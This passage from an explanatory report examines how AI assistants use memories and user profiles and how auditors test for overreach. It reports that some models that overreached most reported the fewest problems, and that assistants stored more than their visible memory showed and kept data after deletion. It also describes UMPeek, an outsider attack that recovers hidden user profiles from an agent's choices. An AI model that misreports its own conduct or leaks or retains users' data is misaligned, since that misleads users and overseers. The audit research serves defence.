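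To appeal, an adult has to hand over a photo of their face or an official document to correct a guess they never asked for, and someone who refuses on privacy grounds stays restricted. Telling the model "I'm 43" should not remove the protections either, because the Spec allows OpenAI to vary rules by the user's age at the system level, which outranks anything a user says. The rule would not work otherwise, since a 14-year-old can type the same words.

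Anthropic, by contrast, requires users of its Claude apps to be at least 18. Its constitution tells Claude to adjust its behavior if there are explicit or implicit signs that it is talking with a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about age based on indirect or inconclusive information. A question about algebra homework would be inconclusive, since it could come from a parent or a teacher. Anthropic also uses classifiers outside the model to detect users who say they are underage, and announced in December 2025 that it was developing one for subtler signs. Mistaking an adult for a minor can be more serious than on ChatGPT, because Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

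In OpenAI's tooth fairy example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the model gently answers that some people believe and some don't, in case a child is listening. This answer suits adults and children fairly well, so the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. The same approach wouldn't work for a question about drug doses, where the right answer for an adult might be wrong for a child.

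Age prediction deliberately changes what a user gets, beyond settling what they meant, so it would count as overreach by the definition used for other profiles. Only protecting children can justify it, and only as far as that purpose requires. An estimate that a user is probably 16 may justify refusing a violent roleplay, but not choosing children's books when the same person asks for "something good on the Civil War". Developers could enforce this limit by keeping the age estimate out of the profile that the assistant uses to interpret requests. They should also tell users when the protections are on, since hidden restrictions would steer users even if the motive were good.

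### What the rules leave open

The first gap is how strong the evidence must be. OpenAI's example starts from a memory that the user is a Giants fan. It doesn't cover a user who once asked about tickets, or a memory that an earlier version of the assistant inferred. Anthropic's word "inconclusive" is no more exact. A fixed probability threshold wouldn't help much, because models' estimates are often badly calibrated. It would be more useful to say which kinds of evidence count, starting with whether the user stated the fact.

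The rules also don't specify when an assistant should disclose that it used a memory. OpenAI's approved answer about the Giants names the team without mentioning the memory, while the reply about the resignation letter begins by mentioning what the user said in the past. Under the Spec's honesty rule, the model should be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising. That is a sensible test for memories too, though OpenAI doesn't apply it to them in these examples.

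Instructions that users have extracted from the products take the opposite approach. These texts are unofficial, may be incomplete and go out of date quickly. An older one from ChatGPT told the model that the user's profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests", and to acknowledge it only when a request was directly related to it. One from Claude in late 2025 told the model to apply memories selectively and not to draw attention to the memory system unless the user asked. Both would prevent many clumsy remarks about remembered details, but an assistant that follows them may use a memory to interpret a request without showing the user that it did. If the assistant always stated its interpretation, and mentioned the memory only when its use would surprise the user, it would avoid most of the clumsiness and still let people correct mistakes.

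The last gap is that the Spec describes the model and not the whole system. In *Inside our approach*, OpenAI explains this limit and lists memory and custom instructions among the features outside the Spec. A model can therefore follow every rule and still give the wrong roster because the memory feature saved a nephew's team as the user's own. A rule to weigh evidence carefully can't make the model consider a source that the software discarded. Rules for what to store, how to label it and when to delete it have to come from elsewhere, such as the limits on sensitive topics that Anthropic sets for Claude's memory.

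### A rule that someone could test

The following rule is an illustration and not any developer's policy. It turns the four questions about overreach into conditions that a tester could check. An assistant may use an item from a user profile to choose between readings of a request only if:

1. without the item, the assistant would have chosen another reading or asked;
2. the item records something this user said or did, with its source and date;
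3. the user provided it for the same kind of task, or asked the assistant to remember it;
4. the answer has the same facts, options and warnings that a stranger with no profile would get after typing the chosen reading in full.

The assistant must also state which interpretation of the request it is answering. If any condition fails, the assistant ignores the item and decides whether to answer, state an assumption or ask as it would have without that item.

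Suppose a user asks, "When do the giants play next?" Last month, in a chat about baseball, they said they follow San Francisco. The remark is recent, first-hand and on the same subject, and without it the assistant would ask which team they meant. The assistant can therefore name the team, give the date of its next game, and include whatever it would tell anyone else who asked about that game.

Suppose a user asks in December, "What should I cook for the holiday?" The profile lists them as Jewish, which the system inferred from their surname. The second condition fails, because a surname is not evidence that someone keeps a holiday. The assistant should ask which holiday they mean. If the user had asked for Hanukkah recipes the year before, the assistant could suggest latkes, say that it assumed Hanukkah, and offer to switch.

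The resignation letter is a close call. The request has only one plausible reading, so the savings goal can't help interpret it, and under the rule, the assistant must write the letter and leave the goal out. OpenAI's rule requires the opposite. There is a good case for that, because the user stated the goal themselves, the decision is hard to reverse, and a friend who knew about the house would probably mention it. But the user probably remembers that they are saving for a house, and OpenAI's approved reply makes them argue for a letter they have already asked for. Writing the letter and adding one sentence about the down payment would respect both the decision and the goal. It seems wrong that the rule forbids even that sentence.

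The rule is arguably too rigid in other cases as well. Suppose a user mentioned a gluten allergy while asking about a rash and now wants "easy dinners". The allergy came up in a different kind of task, so the third condition excludes it, and the assistant might suggest pasta. An exception for safety would let the assistant use the allergy, and another for goals the user has stated would permit the sentence about the house. But each exception gives the assistant more room to decide that its own use of a profile is justified. Without the exceptions, the assistant can still protect the user by asking one question about dietary restrictions.

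The opposite objection is that the rule is too vague. People will disagree about whether ordering food for a conference is the same kind of task as planning family meals. A tester could keep only the cases on which several raters agree, as Mireshghallah and colleagues did. But guidance would help most in the disputed cases.

The first and fourth conditions are easier to check, because a tester can run the same request with and without the item and compare the answers. The second depends on what the memory feature records. If it stores "Giants fan" with no source or date, the assistant can't show that the condition holds, so under this rule it would have to ask the user.

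## Testing whether an assistant oversteps

A counterfactual audit changes one fact in a user's profile, keeps the request the same and compares the answers. An auditor can run one without reading the assistant's instructions or trusting its explanation of an answer. Different answers don't always mean the assistant overstepped, because language models often vary their answers to the same request, and some answers should differ between users.

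### Running a counterfactual audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant lets a user's politics affect the facts it gives. The audit has six steps:

1. Choose factual questions that politics should not affect, such as the top rate of income tax, and ambiguous requests that a profile can properly settle, such as the one about the Giants' roster.
2. Write two profiles that differ only in the user's party.
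3. Ask each question several times with each profile, in new conversations and in random order.
4. Give pairs of answers to graders who don't know which profile produced which answer. They mark material differences, such as another figure or a missing warning, and ignore changes of greeting or style.
5. Repeat the questions with an unchanged profile, and have the same graders compare those answers.
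6. Subtract the rate of differences in step 5 from the rate in step 4.

An auditor can test several attributes at once, as long as some pairs of profiles differ in only one. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) combines two ages, two genders and two nationalities (US-born and immigrant) to make eight versions of each prompt, with all other wording fixed. For each attribute, this gives four pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute.

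The fifth step is necessary even when researchers can set a model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Even at temperature zero and without internet access, models gave varying answers to the same question. Some changes were sudden and lasting. On September 3, several Claude and GPT models shifted at once, and the researchers could not trace the shift to a known update. An auditor who tested one profile on September 2 and the other on September 4 might have mistaken this shift for an effect of the profile.

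A control profile is also useful, because a fault that appears with one profile may appear with many others. Wang and colleagues found that reversing a preference usually reversed the answer. They also took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and retested them under 20 profile conditions. They classed the bias as specific to a profile in 5.5% of cases and as a general tendency in 57.8%.

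### A worked example

In this invented example, an auditor asks 400 factual questions twice each, changing the user's political party between the two runs. Graders find that the answers differ materially on 48 questions, or 12%. The auditor then asks a separate 400 questions twice each with the same prompt and profile, and the answers differ on 20, or 5%. The rate is 7 percentage points higher when the party changes.

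The standard error of that excess is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 0.0196. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 3 to 11 points. The interval excludes zero, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

An excess of 7 points is about 28 of the 400 answers, but the auditor can't tell which 28 of the 48 they are. The figure also doesn't show which party's supporters got the worse answers, so someone has to check each answer against the facts to find out.

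The auditor should assign the 800 questions to the two groups at random. Otherwise the first group might contain harder questions, whose answers vary more anyway. Using the same 400 questions for both comparisons would often give a narrower interval, because each question would act as its own control.

Mistakes by the graders can bias the observed excess. Suppose they catch 80% of real differences and wrongly flag 2% of equivalent pairs. The missed differences shrink the excess, so an observed 7 points would mean a true excess of about 9. If the graders make more mistakes in one group than in the other, the observed excess could be too high or too low.

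Smaller effects take far more questions to detect. The auditor would need about 8,000 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of one percentage point over the same 5% background. A one-point effect could still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### When the answers should differ

When a request is ambiguous, a change in the user profile may call for a different answer, so giving the same answer may be a mistake. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how each profile change should affect the answer, if at all.

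| Request | Change in the profile | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| "Who's on the roster of the giants?" | The user follows New York football instead of San Francisco baseball | A different roster, complete in both cases |
| "Who's on the roster of the giants?" | The user supports another party | The same roster |
| "Would the new tax plan be good for me?" | The user earns twice as much | A different estimated bill |
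| "Would the new tax plan be good for me?" | The user supports another party | The same bill and main objections, perhaps with more on the values the user cares about |

An auditor who counted every difference as a fault would mark down a good assistant on the first and third rows.

An assistant that picks the right team still fails if its answer leaves out the injured players. To catch this, the auditor can ask the New York fan's question in full ("Who is on the New York football Giants' roster?") with no profile, and check whether that answer contains anything the fan didn't get. These answers also vary between runs, so the auditor needs to repeat this comparison.

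### Combining human and machine grading

Human graders are expensive, so Cen and colleagues measured differences between answers automatically. They wrote 573 questions and 22 variations on how to ask them, including opening statements such as "I am a Democrat". A program turned each answer into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between lists, where 0 means identical. Every model in the main comparison showed some sensitivity to the user's stated identity, with an average distance of around 0.08. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive, and GPT-4 was usually the least. GPT-4o reacted most strongly to the user's party.

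These models are long out of date, and the distances are hard to interpret because they don't show whether a reader would understand the issue differently. When asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a self-described Republican more detail on Republican proposals, such as health savings accounts, and told a self-described Democrat that Medicare for All had gained support. Much of the content was the same.

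Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, returned to this data to test whether models answer questions about political candidates differently depending on what they assume about the user's beliefs. They used three models' answers, from a single day, to 186 questions about the election and its candidates. For each model they compared every pair of racial identities and every pair of party labels, with "no label" as one of the options in each set, which made 72 comparisons.

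Participants rated pairs of answers from very dissimilar (0) to very similar (1). They were told to consider facts, tone and framing, and to ignore formatting and style. In each comparison, five people rated each of 40 pairs, for a total of 14,400 ratings from 5,760 people. GPT-5 mini also scored the pairs, including those nobody had rated.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label:

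estimate = machine average on all pairs + (human average − machine average on the pairs that people rated)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine's similarity ratings average 0.80 over all 186 pairs. On the 40 pairs that people also rated, the machine's ratings average 0.78 and the people's average 0.70. The machine's ratings are 0.08 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. As long as the auditor picks the 40 pairs at random, consistently high machine ratings don't bias this estimate.

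Adding machine scores to the human ratings can make the estimate more precise. The variance of the combined estimate is (1/n)(1 − n/N)S², where n is the number of human-rated pairs, N is the number of all pairs, and S² is the variance of the gap between human and machine scores. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 40 ratings alone give an interval of about ±0.07. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.15, the combined interval is about ±0.04. If the machine scores tracked the human scores poorly, the combined interval could be wider than the one from human ratings alone, unless the method gave the machine scores less weight.

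Emmenegger and colleagues narrowed the intervals further by using the other 71 comparisons to learn how machine scores translate into human ones. They proved that this improves on the best existing way of weighting the machine's scores only if the relationship is curved. In tests with very few labels, their main method gave narrower intervals than the standard ones. A variant that relied partly on labels from the comparison itself caught up as the number of labels grew.

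However, the researchers published only the interval widths for the human ratings, not the estimated similarities. The study therefore shows how to answer the question about candidates with fewer resources, but it doesn't answer it. The comparisons also used one answer per prompt and no reruns, so ordinary variation could explain part of any difference. An auditor would still have to decide how dissimilar two answers can be before the difference matters. No statistical method can determine that threshold, which the researchers call a normative choice.

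### Auditing one memory at a time

An auditor can also remove a single memory and see what changes. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used this method to decide which memories an assistant should store. The paper describes a user who asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague's farewell dinner. The assistant saves "user is strictly vegetarian" and, three weeks later, refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday.

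For each candidate memory, a language model writes three future requests. One should benefit from the memory, one has nothing to do with it, and the third changes the person, time or setting so that the memory could mislead. The model answers each request with and without the memory. A judge that doesn't know which answer is which picks the better one. A separate auditor decides whether the memory changed the answer and labels the effect useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The labels earn these points:

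| Request | Useful | Unnecessary | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should benefit | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unrelated | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Could mislead | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A neutral effect scores zero, and a useful effect counts only if the judge preferred the answer with the memory. The system averages the three results, then stores the memory if the average is positive and rejects it if the average is negative. Another judge settles ties.

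In an invented case, a note that the user follows San Francisco helps with a roster question (+1), has no effect on a tax question (0), and misleads the assistant when the user asks on behalf of a nephew who follows New York (−1.5). The average is −0.17, so the system discards a true and useful memory. Keeping the note and restricting where the assistant uses it would be better, but the system can only store or reject a memory.

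The team tested ConMem on 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth storing or not. It made the same choice as the users in 75.2% of cases, only slightly more than the 72.2% that a system would match by storing everything. ConMem rejected only 39.3% of the memories that users didn't want. Among these, it rejected 58.8% of the stale ones but just 12.9% (4 of 31) of those that assistants would apply in the wrong context. An older method, MemoryBank, rejected 69.7% of the unwanted memories, but it also discarded about a third of the wanted ones.

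This audit catches over-personalization less often than any other error. Zhang and colleagues found that the system often kept an unwanted memory because the memory scored well on the helpful request and the risky request didn't expose the problem. One risky request per memory is probably too few, since a preference can be misapplied in many ways.

### Recovering what an assistant knows

A tester may first need to find out what the assistant's memory contains. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden facts, such as a skill, a past event or a liking for blunt feedback. The users asked an assistant for ordinary help on related subjects without stating the facts. A language model then tried to reconstruct all 1,550 facts from the assistant's memory, and another model graded each attempt from 0 to 1.

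| Memory system | Score from the whole memory | Score from the five entries retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| All messages kept verbatim | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Mem0 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| A-Mem | 0.61 | 0.54 |

A fourth system, Mem-T, scored 0.47 from retrieved entries, but its whole memory was too long for the reader to process. Preferences about how to receive help were the easiest to recover, and single past events were the hardest.

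All the systems completed at least 99.8% of the tasks, as did an assistant with no memory, so a user can't tell from good service whether an assistant has a detailed profile. Ma and colleagues treat a high recovery score as success because they want assistants that know their users. A privacy auditor might treat the same score as a warning, particularly if the facts include things the user never meant to reveal.

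MemAudit requires access to the memory, but Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, recovered profiles without it. Their program, UMPeek, acts as an outsider who deals with the user's assistant, such as a hotel or a colleague, and sends only ordinary requests.

Suppose UMPeek requests a restaurant recommendation without mentioning food, and the assistant suggests vegetarian places. The suggestions may be based on information that the user is vegetarian, or they may be a coincidence. To test the guess that the assistant has this information, UMPeek repeats the request and then switches to another task, such as arranging catering. Another vegetarian choice supports the guess, while a steak dinner contradicts it. UMPeek keeps a guess based on a recommendation only if later behavior supports it and nothing contradicts it.

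The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true facts recovered and has a maximum of 1. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven other attacks scored 0.100. The choice of follow-ups mattered more than their number. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, UMPeek scored 0.651, but only 0.281 when it sent about as many requests in a fixed order. The first answer alone revealed almost nothing.

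UMPeek also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, scoring 0.500 with at most three requests, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. That test covered only 20 facts per service, about invented users, and the team had already confirmed that the service had retained those facts. The test doesn't show how much of a typical person's profile an outsider could recover.

The team tested three defenses. One, a kind of counterfactual audit, compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made without the profile, and withholds choices once too much evidence has built up. This reduced UMPeek's average score to 0.187, compared with about 0.32 and 0.44 for the other two defenses, which check each response separately. But it also made the assistant less useful, with a task score of 0.48 on one benchmark, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 under the other two. No setting the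 team tried blocked recovery completely while keeping the full benefit, because a profile that improves an assistant's choices will usually leave traces in them.

### What users, researchers and developers can test

The people with the strongest reason to test an assistant usually have the least access to it.

| Tester | What they can do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| User | Compare an answer with one from an unpersonalized chat, or edit a fact and ask again | The full profile, the product's instructions and the time for hundreds of reruns |
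| Outside researcher | Create accounts with known histories, repeat tests at scale and analyse records that users donate | The exact text that reaches the model, and the activations of closed models |
| Developer | Change one stored item while holding everything else fixed, and inspect the input and activations | Knowledge of what the user meant or would accept, unless they ask |

A user who checks the memory summary sees only part of what the assistant can recall. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers chatted with the assistants as two invented people whose personal details were unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. They then questioned the assistants directly and indirectly. The memory that users could see contained about 20% less, on average, than the assistants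 had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of it.

When the invented users pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more. These figures are rough because there were only two personas, and Anthropic introduced Claude's editable topic files after the tests. Still, users can copy Jarin and colleagues' method by mentioning an invented and very unusual detail, deleting it, and later checking whether the assistant can still produce it.

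Outside researchers can run far more tests, but often on a different system from the one people use. Cen and colleagues queried models through an API because ChatGPT and similar apps limited the number of questions and made it hard to switch off personalization based on earlier chats. In the apps, they would have needed new accounts every day to keep one day's questions from affecting the next. Testing through an API avoids these problems, but it leaves out the memory feature and the product's unpublished instructions.

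Donated records, such as those Dash and colleagues analysed, come from the real product. But they show only what an assistant saved, not which saved item changed a particular answer, and newer memory systems may be harder to trace.

Developers can make the cleanest comparison because they can delete one line from the model's input and rerun the request. They can also probe the model's activations, but a probe can't show that an answer depended on an attribute such as age. Even if removing the attribute changes the answer, that doesn't show the assistant overstepped, because the user may have wanted it to take their age into account.

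### Using AI agents as test users

Most of these tests use short conversations, but a profile can develop over weeks as a user reacts to what the system offers. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of feedback on the social network X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. In a black-box audit, the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Earlier black-box audits relied on either recruited people, whose behavior researchers can't control, or scripted accounts that behaved unrealistically.

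The team deployed 1,120 accounts run by AI agents for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Each agent followed one of 14 personas, based on census data and a political survey, and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. All agents with the same persona had the same instructions, but some of their accounts displayed a different age, gender or location. The researchers could then attribute differences in the feed to the displayed attribute, whereas real users of different ages, for example, also have different habits.

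Changing an attribute had little effect on average across all personas, but the average hid effects that differed between personas, sometimes in opposite directions. Effects within single personas were statistically significant about twice as often as chance would produce, which suggests that roughly half of the significant results may be false alarms. An auditor of an assistant should likewise check groups of users separately and expect some false alarms, since 72 comparisons with 95% intervals would produce three or four even if nothing were wrong.

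Morosini and colleagues ran their audit on X, where the agents posted nothing of their own. Their design would be harder to apply to an assistant, which reads everything its user writes. An agent playing a retired Republican might reveal the character's age and politics in its wording, whatever the profile says. To prevent this, the auditor would have to set the messages in advance, losing some of the realism that the agents provide.

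### How an audit can mislead

Most of these audits use invented users, because researchers can't know every fact about a real one. Invented users can't object to an answer, and they tend to be more consistent than real people, who change their minds, share accounts and ask questions on behalf of relatives. ConMem used real people's decisions about which memories to keep, but a language model wrote the underlying conversations after seeing those decisions. The researchers tried to remove any hints of the decisions from the conversations, though subtle ones could remain.

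Automated graders introduce their own biases. In ConMem's main test, one model, Qwen3.8-Max, wrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers, so it could miss the same problem at every stage. When the team used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, average accuracy on wanted and unwanted memories rose from 64% to 71%. Li and colleagues matched words instead of using a model grader, but that method can reject a correct guess in unfamiliar wording. Human checks help show how far to trust a grader. In MemAudit, for example, people agreed in 71 of 86 cases with the automated judgement of whether a user had disclosed a fact.

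A model's judgement of its own answers is even weaker evidence. Some of the models that overreached most in Sun and colleagues' tests reported the fewest problems, so an auditor can't use these reports to measure overreach.

An assistant can also score well on a test by ignoring the user's profile. Suppose an audit contains 400 factual questions and 50 ambiguous requests. One assistant never uses a profile, so its factual answers are all unaffected, and it guesses the right reading of 20 ambiguous requests. Another reads 45 of those requests correctly, but lets the profile improperly change 28 factual answers. The first scores 420 out of 450 and the second 417. With 200 ambiguous requests and the same rates, the first scores 480 out of 600 and the second 552. Because the ranking depends on the mix of questions, the auditor should report the two results separately. The auditor should also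 count clarifying questions, because an assistant that asks about everything would never misuse a profile but would soon tire its users.
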